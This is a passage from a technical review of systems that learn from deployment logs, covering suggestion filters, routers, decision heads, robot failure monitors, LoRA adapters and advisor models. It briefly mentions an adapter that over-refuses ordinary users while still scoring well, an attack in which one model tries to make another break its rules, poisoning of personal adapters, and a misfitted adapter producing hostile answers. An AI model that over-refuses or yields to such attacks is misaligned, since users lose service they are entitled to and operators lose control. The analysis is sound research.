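In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) tried to infer that state from behaviour. Their filter runs before the base model and uses typing speed, pauses, undo commands, error counts and the share of suggestions the programmer has accepted in the current session. The only information it uses from the code itself is a score for the file's complexity. They trained it on 2,318 logged suggestions, 426 of them accepted, and set it to block requests when the estimated chance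 of acceptance was 10% or less. On 464 suggestions held back for testing, it would have blocked 42% of the rejected ones and 3.5% of the accepted ones.

Programmers at a research centre used the plugin for four months. Before the filter was added, they accepted 18.4% of suggestions. With the filter, the plugin suppressed 35% of the calls to the base model, and programmers accepted 34.2% of the remaining suggestions. However, only nine people used the plugin regularly, and the study compared two periods instead of assigning the filter at random.

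### Acceptance per suggestion and per opportunity

The near-doubling of the acceptance rate overstates the benefit, because blocked requests drop out of the denominator. A filter that removes only bad suggestions raises the rate even if programmers accept exactly as many suggestions as before. Counting every request as an opportunity avoids this problem:

| | Before the filter | With the filter |
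|---|---|---|
| Requests (opportunities) | 2,319 | 2,190 |
| Suggestions shown | 2,319 | 1,422 |
| Suggestions accepted | 427 | 486 |
| Accepted per suggestion shown | 18.4% | 34.2% |
| Accepted per opportunity | 18.4% | 22.2% |

Acceptances per opportunity rose by about a fifth. This rise can't be a direct effect of the filter, since blocking a suggestion never adds an acceptance. In the offline test, the filter removed 42% of the rejected suggestions and 3.5% of the accepted ones, which would lift an acceptance rate of 18.4% to about 27%, well short of the observed 34.2%. The rest of the increase may come from easier tasks, from programmers getting used to the plugin, or from programmers paying closer attention to suggestions once there were fewer of them. The firmest result is that the filter saved 768 model calls.

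In the 2023 study, a more aggressive setting would have hidden 53% of suggestions, of which programmers had rejected 91%. Mozannar and colleagues calculate that this would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but they expect that figure to be too high. The same arithmetic, applied to their rates, gives 38%. Of every 100 suggestions, programmers accepted 22.5. The filter would have hidden 52.9, including 4.6 that they accepted, leaving 17.9 acceptances among 47.1 suggestions. The acceptance rate would have risen by two thirds, but programmers would have lost a fifth of the suggestions they accepted.

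Acceptance also doesn't measure how useful a suggestion is. Mozannar and colleagues took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every point, and had a model trained on acceptances pick the version a programmer would be most likely to accept. When the prompt already contained some of the solution, the model's pick for more than 60 problems stopped within the first fifth of the text. For at least 40, it was a single token (a word or part of one). Shorter suggestions are more likely to be right, so a system that maximises acceptance will tend to offer very short ones.

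GitHub met this problem with the original Copilot, which it had optimised for acceptance. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the accepted characters that stay in the code. The extension that Thakkar examined checked whether an accepted suggestion had survived by comparing it with the surrounding code at five times, from 15 seconds to 10 minutes after acceptance.

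In *The Golden Metrics*, Nick proposes a related measure, characters per opportunity, on behalf of a rival assistant, Codeium. It multiplies the share of opportunities in which the assistant attempts a suggestion, the share of attempts that reach the programmer, the acceptance rate and the average length of an accepted suggestion. A filter that blocks more requests lowers the first factor, so blocking alone cannot improve the score. A model could still pad its suggestions, although Nick argues that nobody can game the measure. An early version of GitHub's training had a similar effect, producing overlong completions with too many comments.

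### Training the model itself to hold back

Cursor trained its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, to make no suggestion when its prediction was likely to be wrong, instead of adding a separate filter. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that they considered a filter like Copilot's but rejected it because the Tab model already represents the code in far more detail than a handful of features can.

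The training method is a policy gradient. The model behaves partly at random, and each update makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is higher than the reward of 0 for showing nothing if and only if p is above 25%. In general, rewards of 1 − c and −c produce a cutoff of c, so the developer sets the cutoff by choosing the rewards, and the model never has to output p. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

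The method needs data from the current version of the model because the update formula holds only for actions that this version chose. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Total acceptances hardly change if the number of opportunities stays the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers used to accept 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790. The benefit is that they would dismiss about 487 suggestions instead of 700.

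GitHub reports a similar pattern for its own next-edit feature, from A/B tests of each release against the previous one. The May 2025 model showed 18.8% fewer suggestions and had a 23.2% higher acceptance rate, which implies that the total number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same. The November model showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate, which implies about 4% fewer accepted suggestions.

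Cursor's approach makes the decision to show no suggestion harder to inspect. The operator of a separate filter can record every blocked request with its score, and can switch the filter off. In Tab, the same weights generate suggestions and determine when to show none, so undoing a bad update means restoring an earlier version of the whole model.

### Routers that see one model's result

Many routers learn from test sets in which every model has answered every question, but a live log shows only how the chosen model did. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, train a router called BaRP on such partial feedback. The reward for each request is

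r = w_q · q − w_c · c

Here q is the quality of the answer and c its cost, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights w_q and w_c add up to 1 and form the preference vector, which represents how much the operator cares about each. Suppose a strong model scores 0.9 for quality and 0.8 for cost, and a cheap one scores 0.7 and 0.1. The strong model wins 0.56 to 0.54 with weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for cost, but the cheap one wins 0.30 to 0.05 with equal weights.

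A frozen text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers. Two small networks, the only parts that change in training, combine this list with the preference vector and give each model a probability. For every training prompt, the program draws a random preference vector, picks a model according to the probabilities, and makes that pick more likely if its reward was above the batch average. A bonus for spreading the probabilities keeps the router trying different models. Because BaRP trains on many preference vectors, an operator can change the vector for a single request without retraining. Moving w_c from 0.2 to 0.8 cut the average cost by about four fifths.

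The feedback was simulated, since the benchmark logs contained every model's result but training used only the chosen model's. The 11 candidate models date from 2023, and the largest was a version of GPT-4. Across eight tasks, BaRP averaged 70.8%, against 68.5% for sending everything to GPT-4, at about a seventh of the cost. The lead in quality comes from two question-answering datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On each of the other six tasks, BaRP and GPT-4 scored within 1.3 points of each other, so the cost saving is the more dependable result.

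BaRP also did better than GraphRouter, a router that learned from every model's answers and averaged 60.6%. Partial feedback is unlikely to be the reason, since it contains strictly less information. The two routers differ in design, so measuring how much partial feedback hurts performance would require training BaRP with partial feedback and again with every model's answers.

### Decision heads that learn from failures

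Software that uses a decision head sometimes needs a measure of how far to trust the head's choice. Chosen-Action Proper Scoring (CAPS, November 2026), Yuan's method for training a decision head from logs, aims to produce probabilities that match how often the head is right. The head is a small language model, Qwen3, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights, which stay frozen while training changes only a low-rank adapter added to them. The experiments don't include a larger model for the head to direct.

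For each logged decision, the loss is

(r − p_a)²

where p_a is the probability the head gave to the option it chose, and r is 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose the shop's head sends ten similar messages to the returns team, and seven of them belong there. The average loss is 0.21 if the head's probability is 70% and 0.30 if it is 100%. Training therefore moves the probability towards the true success rate.

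It is common to train only on the successes, which removes the three misrouted messages from the data. The remaining seven all push the probability towards 100%, so the head becomes overconfident.

Yuan tested both methods on Banking77, a set of customers' messages to a bank, each labelled with its purpose. Every message became a choice among ten options. The head picked one, with some added randomness, and the log recorded only whether the pick was right. The results for the smaller model after 5,000 logged choices were:

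| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting head | 85.1% | 0.063 |
| Successes only | 90.5% | 0.078 |
| CAPS | 93.1% | 0.025 |
| Correct labels for every message | 94.6% | 0.022 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the head's confidence and its accuracy. The difference matters most for software that acts only above a confidence threshold. At a 95% threshold, the head trained on successes would act on 916 of every 1,000 messages and get about 53 of them wrong. The CAPS head would act on 743 and get about 10 wrong, leaving staff to handle 257 messages instead of 84.

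Failures are even more useful when the starting head makes many mistakes. On a dataset of messages labelled by emotion, the logged picks were right less than half the time, and CAPS reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for training on successes.

The same formula works badly as a reward for a policy gradient. Suppose the right option has a probability of 60% and two wrong ones have 30% and 10%. A reward of 1 − (r − p_a)² gives 0.84 for picking the right option, 0.91 for the likelier wrong one and 0.99 for the least likely. A low probability on a wrong option is a good forecast, so the reward pushes the head towards the options it gives the lowest probability. In one run, accuracy on sentiment questions fell from 63.6% to 11.1%.

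All the CAPS results come from simulated feedback. The head trained on successes was trained only once, while the CAPS figures in the table are averages over three runs. One of the ten Banking77 options, "other", was always wrong and accounted for 27% of the failures. CAPS could learn directly from those failures to avoid it, but the other method was not trained on them. This may explain part of CAPS's lead on Banking77, though the emotion dataset has no such option.

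Real outcomes are also less reliable than the clean labels in these tests. When Yuan reversed 30% of the logged outcomes at random, CAPS eventually memorised the errors and its accuracy fell to 73.4%, below that of the starting head. Accuracy fell by only about four points if training stopped when predictions on held-out outcomes were at their best. Even with clean outcomes, the adapted head lost 2.7 to 4.3 points on the questions it had originally learned to answer.

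### Robot monitors that keep learning

Robots that attempt one task after another also produce a clear outcome each time. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. During each attempt, the monitor computes a risk score from the model's internal activations and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

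The robot's model does not learn from these outcomes, and most of the monitor is frozen too. After each attempt, the system refits only the monitor's last layer, a list of 130 weights θ. It chooses the θ that minimises

Σ (y − θ·z)² + a‖θ − θ̄‖²

The sum runs over all past attempts, with slightly less weight on older ones. The vector z holds the monitor's features at a given moment, and y is 1 if the attempt failed and 0 if it succeeded. The second term pulls θ towards θ̄, its value before deployment, with strength a. When there are few outcomes, the monitor therefore ranks attempts much as it did before release. The system keeps running totals instead of storing attempts, so its memory use doesn't grow.

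The threshold follows a separate rule and moves only after successful attempts, since an alarm can be false only when the attempt succeeds. With a target of 10% false alarms, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and each success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. The increases and decreases balance when one success in ten sets off the alarm. If the threshold also moved after failures, correct alarms would raise it too. In one set of simulated tasks, updating after failures as well as successes cut the share of failures that the monitor caught from 94% to 29%.

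Jadhav and colleagues measured how often a failed attempt got a higher risk score than a successful one at the same task, where 0.5 is chance. In simulation, with changes such as dimmer light or a moved camera, the learning monitor beat a frozen copy on four of five test suites, by 0.02 to 0.05. They then replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms in which the task or model version switched without warning. After a switch, the learning monitor averaged 0.66 and the frozen one 0.54. The two were level for the first ten runs, but by runs 21 to 30 the learning monitor led 0.71 to 0.51.

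Each of these switches changed the robot's fine-tuned model as well as its task, so the real recordings don't isolate the effect of changing the task around a fixed model. Before any switch, the frozen monitor did better than the one that kept learning (0.62 against 0.56), so continued learning makes the monitor worse when conditions are stable. The monitor has not yet run on a live robot.

### What these components hide from themselves

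The shop's filter could not learn from the drafts it had held back, and all these components share that limitation. Al Awad and colleagues' filter blocked 768 suggestions. Nobody knows how many of them would have been useful, and retraining the filter on the other 1,422 would not reveal this. The filter's strongest predictor is the programmer's recent acceptance rate, so a run of rejections can lead to blocked requests, and the programmer cannot raise that rate while requests are blocked. Mozannar and colleagues recommend a keyboard shortcut that overrides the filter, which would supply some evidence, but only from programmers who think to use it.

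Once trained, BaRP always sends a request to the model with the highest probability. Its live log would give that model a propensity of 1 and all the others 0, so the log could not be used for an off-policy estimate of how a different choice would have performed. Yuan's log avoids this problem because the head sometimes picked at random. On Banking77, 58% of the failures were on options other than the head's first choice, and a head that always took its first choice would not have recorded those failures.

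When a monitor's alarm stops a robot, nobody finds out whether the attempt would have succeeded. Jadhav and colleagues simulated stopping half of the runs with alarms, and the monitor's ranking score fell by at most 0.019. In that test, though, the rule that sets the alarm threshold still received the outcome of every run. If every alarm stopped the robot, no run with an alarm could count as a success. The threshold would then drop by 0.005 after each success and never rise, so the robot would stop more and more often.

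Letting a few hidden items through at random provides the missing evidence, but slowly. A random 5% of the plugin's blocked requests would have come to 38 suggestions. Programmers would have accepted about one of them if the filter worked as well as it did in the offline test, and about four if one in ten blocked suggestions was useful. A difference that small can easily arise by chance, so a sample this size could reveal a badly broken filter but would probably miss a mildly faulty one.

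## Adapters trained from user logs

An adapter changes what the frozen model writes, whereas a filter or router can only choose among outputs the model already produces. If customers complain that the shop's refund letters are too formal, a filter can hold the letters back, but an adapter can make the model write less formal ones.

### How a low-rank adapter works

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which multiplies one list of numbers to produce another. LoRA adds a scaled version of the product BA to a frozen matrix W₀:

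W′ = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Training changes only A and B. The engineer chooses the rank r and the scaling constant α beforehand. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, A is 8 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 8, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many.

A condenses the 4,096 inputs into eight numbers, and B turns those into an adjustment to all 4,096 outputs. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly as it did without the adapter. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3 on their tasks, although its matrices allow a rank of up to 12,288. Merging BA into W₀ avoids any slowdown but makes it hard to batch requests that need different adapters.

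An adapter with few numbers can still change behaviour a great deal. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can take, but not its size. Zou and Donz (2026), in *LARC*, state the only general limit for an input x:

‖BAx‖ ≤ ‖B‖ · ‖A‖ · ‖x‖

The bars denote size. If training makes B a hundred times larger, the correction also becomes a hundred times larger, even though the rank is still 8. The later layers then receive altered numbers, and one changed word affects every word after it. Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code adapter, for example, produced some hostile answers to unrelated questions.

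Zou and Donz also show that an operator who saves only the product BA can't reproduce the next update. If A and B are single numbers rather than matrices, the product is zero both when A = 1 and B = 0 and when A = 2 and B = 0, so the two models behave identically. But if both take the same training step on the same feedback, the product can change four times as much in the second model as in the first. To replay or audit a series of updates, the operator needs A, B and the state of the training program.

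### From complaints to adapters

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, describe a complete pipeline called UNO, which trains a separate adapter for each kind of request:

1. UNO discards conversations in which the user wrote nothing after the first answer. The base model turns the remaining follow-up messages into rules. One user, who had asked for a news report on a brain-recording study, then wanted a comparison with earlier work and an explanation of a technical term. These became two rules for such reports.
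2. The base model rewrites its original answer to follow the rules. The rewritten answer and the original form a preference pair, with the rewritten one marked as better.
3. A text encoder represents each request and its rules as a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups the records that lie close together.
4. UNO measures what Wang and colleagues call the "cognitive gap". The base model predicts, without seeing the feedback, which rules a good answer should follow. A second model scores how far these are from the user's rules, on a scale from 0 to 1, and UNO averages the scores over each cluster.
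5. If the average is 0.45 or less, UNO trains an expert adapter, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.
6. A judge compares the expert's answers with the base model's on requests held out from training. UNO keeps the expert only if it wins more than 53% of the comparisons.
7. If the gap is larger, or the expert fails the check, UNO trains a critic adapter instead. The critic reads a request and a draft, and writes the rules that a user would probably have asked for.

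When a new request arrives, UNO finds the nearest cluster. If that cluster has an expert adapter, the adapter answers directly. If it has a critic adapter, the base model writes a draft, the critic comments on it, and the base model revises it. If no cluster is close enough, the base model answers alone.

### Is familiar feedback safer?

UNO chooses between an expert and a critic to address what Wang and colleagues call the signal-or-noise dilemma. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that opened software can be returned. If the model would never have predicted this, it cannot distinguish a customer who knows about a new rule from one who is wrong. UNO therefore trains experts only on feedback close to what the model would have predicted, assuming that such feedback contains less noise.

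Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this assumption. Let q be the share of good records in the log, H the probability that a good record has a small gap, and N the probability that a noisy one does. The share of noise among the small-gap records is

(1 − q)N / [(1 − q)N + qH]

Suppose 70% of the records are good and 30% are noisy. If 40% of the good records but only 5% of the noisy ones have a small gap, keeping only the small-gap records cuts the share of noise from 30% to about 5%. If 40% of the noisy records also have a small gap, the share stays at 30%.

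The assumption is reasonable for random noise, such as a message about something else, but weaker for mistakes that users like. If customers like hearing that a refund will arrive tomorrow, a model could easily predict the rule "promise a definite date". The gap would then be small, and the expert adapter would learn to make promises the shop can't keep.

Wang and colleagues did not label which records were noise, so their experiments don't test the assumption directly. They tested whether the gap predicts which clusters will produce a successful expert. With Qwen3-8B, six of the 12 clusters across four tasks were unsuitable for an expert. The gap identified four of these before training, and the judge rejected the other two afterwards. The gap scored 0.889 at ranking clusters and the model's ordinary confidence scored 0.861, where 1 is perfect. Six suitable and six unsuitable clusters form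 36 pairs, so the gap put 32 pairs in the right order and confidence put 31. A difference of one pair is too small to show that the gap is the better measure.

The judge by itself also identified the clusters on which training failed. Measuring the gap first did not improve the final answers, but it reduced the amount of expert training by 0% to 78%, depending on the task.

The quality of the experts therefore depends mostly on the judge, which is the base model with the users' rules in its prompt. The rules make it harder for an adapter to win just by writing in a style the judge likes. However, an error in a rule affects both the training data and the test. The judge may also miss errors that no rule mentions. Wang and colleagues present an expert adapter's draft court judgment as one example of improvement, and praise it for quoting the relevant laws in full. The draft describes the defendant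 as a secondary participant who deserves a lighter sentence, although he took 70% of the stolen money according to the facts printed with it.

### How well UNO worked

The main tests use MemoryBench, a benchmark in which a program plays the user and comments on each model's answers. The methods learn from these logs and then answer new requests. The scores for Qwen3-8B, on a scale where higher is better, were:

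| Method | Short request, long answer | Short request, short answer | Long request, long answer | Long request, short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 74.4 | 72.4 | 63.4 | 46.9 |
| Keyword search of past conversations | 74.5 | 72.7 | 61.5 | 48.4 |
| Preference training on all pairs together | 70.4 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 47.1 |
| Training to imitate the rewritten answers | 70.0 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 48.8 |
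| UNO | 77.1 | 76.3 | 64.2 | 50.0 |

UNO also scored highest on all four tasks with a second model, phi-4, but its lead over the unaided base model was statistically significant in only 4 of the 8 comparisons across both models. Five systems that store past conversations in a memory beat the unaided Qwen3-8B in 3 of 19 comparisons.

Training on all the pairs together sometimes hurt performance. On long requests with short answers, it cut phi-4's score from 46.5 to 32.6, while UNO raised the original score to 52.6.

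Wang and colleagues also tested UNO with parts removed. On short requests with long answers, Qwen3-8B scored 76.4 with experts only, 75.4 with critics only and 71.0 without clustering. When they dropped the judge and used each adapter as it stood at the end of training, the model scored 69.2, below the 74.4 it scored with no adapter. Putting the extracted rules into the prompt instead of training on them gave 72.4 at best.

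MemoryBench's logs are simulated. Human annotators could not tell them from real ones, but real customers may complain about different things. Another test used 1,200 real conversations between people and other models. UNO's answers beat the original answers more often than any other method's did, although a reward model rather than a person judged them.

UNO has not run in a live service. Its extra drafts and comments make answers take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average. Wang and colleagues estimate that UNO would need 200 to 1,000 adapters to serve 100 million conversations a day, and a faster clustering method than the one they tested.

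### When to update, and what to keep

UNO mostly learns from a large batch of logs at once, but other designs update more often. *SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives each user a personal adapter. *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service"; Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) trains an adapter in the background while an agent works. LARC (Zou and Donz) updates a very small adapter whenever the results of earlier predictions arrive.

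| Design | What triggers an update | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|
| SPRInG | The end of a period of the user's activity | The adapter, and up to 50 past texts that it still predicts poorly |
| CLaaS | At least 32 recorded examples in the buffer | The adapter, and up to 512 recent examples, each for a limited number of updates |
| LARC | The arrival of one or more delayed results | The adapter, and up to 16 finished cases in a separate memory |

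SPRInG tries to train only on signs that a user's preferences have changed. It gives each new text the score

S = −log(p_adapter / p_base) + log p_base

where p_adapter and p_base are the probabilities that the model gives the text with and without the current adapter, and the logarithms are averages per token. The first term is high for texts that the adapter has not yet learned, and the second is low for gibberish. If the base model's average is −2.0 and the adapter's is −2.5, the score is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5. If the adapter has already raised the average to −1.2, the score drops to −2.8. The system trains on the top 30% of texts in each period. Since there is always a top 30%, the adapter changes every period, even if the user's preferences haven't.

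Kim and Kim used real researchers' abstracts and Amazon customers' reviews, rather than reactions to a model's output. Each task covered 100 people, with five periods per person. SPRInG's drafts were closer than any rival method's to what the person went on to write. On ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts share, SPRInG scored 0.190 for abstracts and 0.142 for reviews, compared with 0.164 and 0.125 for the best competing continual-learning method.

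Most of that gain came from old texts that the system retrieves while writing. The adapter alone scored 0.155 for abstracts, compared with 0.147 for the base model, and gave no improvement on reviews. The selection rule accounted for only half the benefit of training on selected abstracts. On ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, training on all the abstracts gave 0.300, a random 30% gave 0.312, and the top 30% gave 0.324, so the other half came from training on less data. A week of gift shopping can also look like a lasting change of taste, and an attacker could plant texts to steer the adapter.

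CLaaS deals with agents that can't repeat a situation to see how a different action would have turned out. It records each attempt once and uses it for several updates. Because the adapter changes between updates, the training formula weights each attempt by the ratio of its probability under the current adapter to its probability when it was recorded, and limits the effect of extreme ratios. These ratios are much like the propensity weights used for off-policy estimates.

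Fallah and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated scenarios in which Qwen3-8B had to obey several rules while another model tried to make it break them. The attacker had three tries and received the outcome of each, and a program checked the answers. The base model withstood 27.2% of the attacks, and the best version of CLaaS withstood 75.2%. Putting feedback from earlier attacks into the prompt gave 24.1%. In the best version, a slowly changing copy of the model receives the checker's feedback, and the adapter is trained to imitate that copy.

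The best version reached 75.2% when the system reused attempts for 50 updates, but only 45.3% when it discarded them after one. A simpler algorithm, REINFORCE++, improved with reuse for up to 25 updates, but its training collapsed at 50 because the old attempts no longer resembled what the current adapter would do. The 75.2% includes results on scenarios used for training. On scenarios the system had not yet trained on, the best version averaged 61.2%. The experiment did not measure how the agent treats ordinary users, so an adapter that made the agent refuse too much might still have scored well.

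The LARC experiment is a warning about delayed feedback. Zou and Donz put an adapter of 12,288 numbers in front of a frozen model with about a billion weights. The system had to predict how automatic software tests would end: in success, failure, cancellation or some other way. They replayed 3,321 public test jobs from the programming libraries NumPy and pandas in time order, and the system learned each result only when the job had finished. Prediction error (lower is better) was:

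| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Adapter trained in advance, with no live updates | 0.1274 |
| The same adapter with live updates | 0.1808 |
| Live updates from shuffled results | 0.3305 |
| A mixture of four simple predictors | 0.1024 |

Updates from true results harmed the adapter much less than updates from shuffled ones, so they carried some information, but the adapter still performed better without them. The first 11 pandas results to arrive were all "other", but the 37 jobs that started just afterwards ended in 24 successes and 13 cancellations. Results arrive in the order jobs finish, so a batch can poorly predict the outcomes of jobs that are just starting.

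The updates were also too large. In all three runs, the first pandas update increased the error even on the eight jobs it had just trained on. Making every update ten times smaller did not consistently improve later predictions. The test covers only one small model and two projects. A single NumPy code change had half the weight in the score, but the methods ranked the same under other weightings.

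In another task, the same kind of adapter learned well from immediate feedback. The model had to choose among four programs after seeing how many errors each had made on a few examples. Two updates cut its expected error from 54% to 29%, but choosing the program with the fewest errors on those examples gave an error of 0.8%. Before training an adapter on delayed or numerical feedback, an operator should check whether a simple rule does better.

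### Forgetting and interference

An adapter can forget what it learned last month because every update changes the same matrices, A and B. *GAIN* (2026), which proposes an alternative to LoRA, reports the perplexity of one LoRA adapter trained on eight subject areas in turn. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. On the first area, it was 31% below the original model's after training on that area, but 44% above after training on the other seven. Smaller training steps cause almost no forgetting with a single area, but they still led to average forgetting of 10.2% after all eight.

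LoRA can forget much less than full retraining. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that BERT, a small language model, had average forgetting of 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full retraining. The fully retrained model still finished with higher average accuracy (64.5% versus 59.5%), so it must have learned more initially.

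Replaying old data often helps, as it did at Airbnb, but is not always enough. Kim and Kim kept training one kind of personal adapter on each user's whole history. The adapter's ROUGE-1 score on the current period's abstracts fell from 0.319 to 0.282 over four periods, ending below the base model's 0.298. A method that mixed selected old texts with new ones stayed at about 0.337.

UNO limits forgetting by giving each cluster its own adapter, so training one for refunds can't overwrite another for deliveries. The number of adapters then grows with the variety of requests. *Route, Reuse, Repurpose* describes a system with a fixed maximum. It sends each request to the adapter trained on the most similar requests and creates a new adapter for unfamiliar ones. Once the pool is full, it repurposes the least-used adapter, which by design erases what that adapter had learned. The erased adapter may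 still matter. For example, a shop may rarely get questions about product recalls but still need to answer them correctly.

Combining adapters causes a different problem, because each one learned its correction without the others present. Suppose the base model outputs 5 where two tasks both need 8. Each adapter learns to add 3, so together they produce 11. Halving both corrections brings the output back to 8, but when only one adapter makes a correction, the output is 6.5 instead of 8.

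*Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports that adding adapters together lowered scores by 10.5 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 18.3 on the programming test HumanEval. Scaling the corrections by 0.5 almost eliminated the loss. Some apparent interference comes from faulty adapters. Of 80 public adapters chosen at random, only six passed an audit for the base model they were supposed to fit. Of those that loaded, 66% had a base-model mismatch.

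### Why an adapter needs its original base model

An adapter learns to correct one particular W₀, using the activations it receives from that model's earlier layers. Retraining the base model changes both W₀ and those activations, so the old correction may be too large, unnecessary or aimed at the wrong features, even if the adapter file still loads without an error.

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested personal adapters that tag films the way a particular user would. When the adapters were copied from Qwen3-4B to a later version with the same architecture, accuracy dropped by 7.2 percentage points, falling for 18 of the 19 users. The copied adapters also changed 23% of the previously correct answers. The next generation of Qwen has fewer layers, different kinds of layers and a larger vocabulary, so it could not load the old adapters.

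An operator can reduce the risk of an unnoticed mismatch by storing a checksum of the base weights with each adapter and refusing to load the adapter on any other base. The operator can't do this with a rented model if the provider doesn't reveal when the weights change.

Each custom adapter for Apple's on-device model fits only one version of that model, as a developer noted on the *Adapter Training Toolkit* forum page when asking for tools for the next version. The reply was that Apple's operating systems would no longer support adapters from version 27. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* page confirms that the last release of the toolkit does not work with version 27 or later.

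Where adapters remain possible, retraining them on the new base is the most reliable solution, but *ReLoRA* (2026) points out that retraining many adapters delays every service that depends on them. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes converting an adapter without training or data by aligning the main directions of the old and new weight matrices. When Chen and colleagues tried one published method of mapping weights between two versions of Microsoft's Phi model, it performed poorly.

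Their own method uses the old model, with its adapter, as a teacher. The phone keeps the film descriptions but not the user's tags. The old model gives a probability for each possible tag, and a new adapter learns to reproduce those probabilities on the new base. On film tagging, this preserved pre-upgrade accuracy and came within 1.7 points of retraining with the user's real tags. On one phone, the process took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery.

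This method passes on the old model's mistakes along with the user's preferences. It also carries over what the adapter learned from tags the phone has since deleted, which matters if a user asks for their data to be erased.

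## Small models that advise a frozen larger model

An operator can attach an adapter only to a model whose weights it can load. If the operator rents its base model and can only exchange text with it, it can instead train a small model to write advice into the larger model's prompt. UNO's critic adapter similarly comments on a draft, but an advisor is a separate model and can work with any base model that accepts text.

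### Training through a model that gives no gradients

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, train such advisors using only scores for the larger model's answers. Their method, Advisor Models, repeats four steps:

1. The advisor reads a request and writes several different pieces of advice.
2. The program adds each piece to a separate copy of the prompt, and the frozen model answers every copy.
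3. A scoring program gives each answer a reward.
4. The program changes the advisor's weights so that the advice behind the better answers becomes more likely.

Write x for the request, z for the advice, y for the answer and R for the reward. The advisor A, with weights φ, produces z, and the frozen model p, with weights θ, produces y. Training looks for the φ that maximises the average reward:

J(φ) = E[ R(x, y) ], with z ~ A_φ(· | x) and y ~ p_θ(· | x, z)

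The probability of a piece of advice followed by an answer is A_φ(z | x) · p_θ(y | x, z). Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the first term depends on φ. The gradient, which is the direction in which to change φ, is therefore

∇J(φ) = E[ R(x, y) · ∇log A_φ(z | x) ]

The operator can calculate this without seeing inside the frozen model, which affects the formula only through its answers and their rewards.

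Asawa and colleagues use GRPO, an algorithm that compares several pieces of advice for the same request. Each piece gets a credit of (R − mean)/(standard deviation), where R is its reward and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over the group. Suppose the shop's advisor writes eight pieces of advice about one late parcel, and two of them lead to a correct reply. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the two successful pieces each get a credit of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the advisor learns nothing from that request.

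This credit is crude because it applies equally to every word of the advice, so a useless sentence gets the same credit as a useful one next to it. Good advice can also get a bad score because the larger model happened to make a mistake. Averaging the scores of several answers to the same advice would reduce this noise, but Asawa and colleagues found it too expensive. Even with one answer per piece of advice, 20 passes through 200 requests, with eight pieces of advice per request on each pass, require 32,000 calls to the larger model.

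### From a cheap model to a stronger one

To save money, they trained each advisor with a cheap model and then attached it to a stronger one that it had never worked with:

| Task | Cheap model alone | With untrained advisor | With trained advisor | Stronger model alone | With the same trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations (% correct) | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Translation from Kalamang (similarity score) | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
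| Software fixes (average steps, fewer is better) | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 31.7 | 26.3 |

The stronger models were GPT-5.2 for tax, GPT-5 for translation and Gemini 3 Pro for software. An untrained advisor made the tax results worse, so the gain comes from training the advisor, not just from adding a second model. GEPA, which searches for one fixed prompt, reached only 58.4% on tax and 33.0 on translation.

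The software task shows why the choice of reward matters. With an untrained advisor, the larger model took fewer steps, but the share of problems it solved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. The training reward was zero for an unsolved problem and between 0.5 and 1 for a solved one, with higher rewards for fewer steps. After training, the share solved returned to 61.2%, and most of the saving in steps remained. The paper's abstract reports a 24.6% cut in steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure matches the result for the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the step counts for Gemini 3 Pro imply a cut of 17%.

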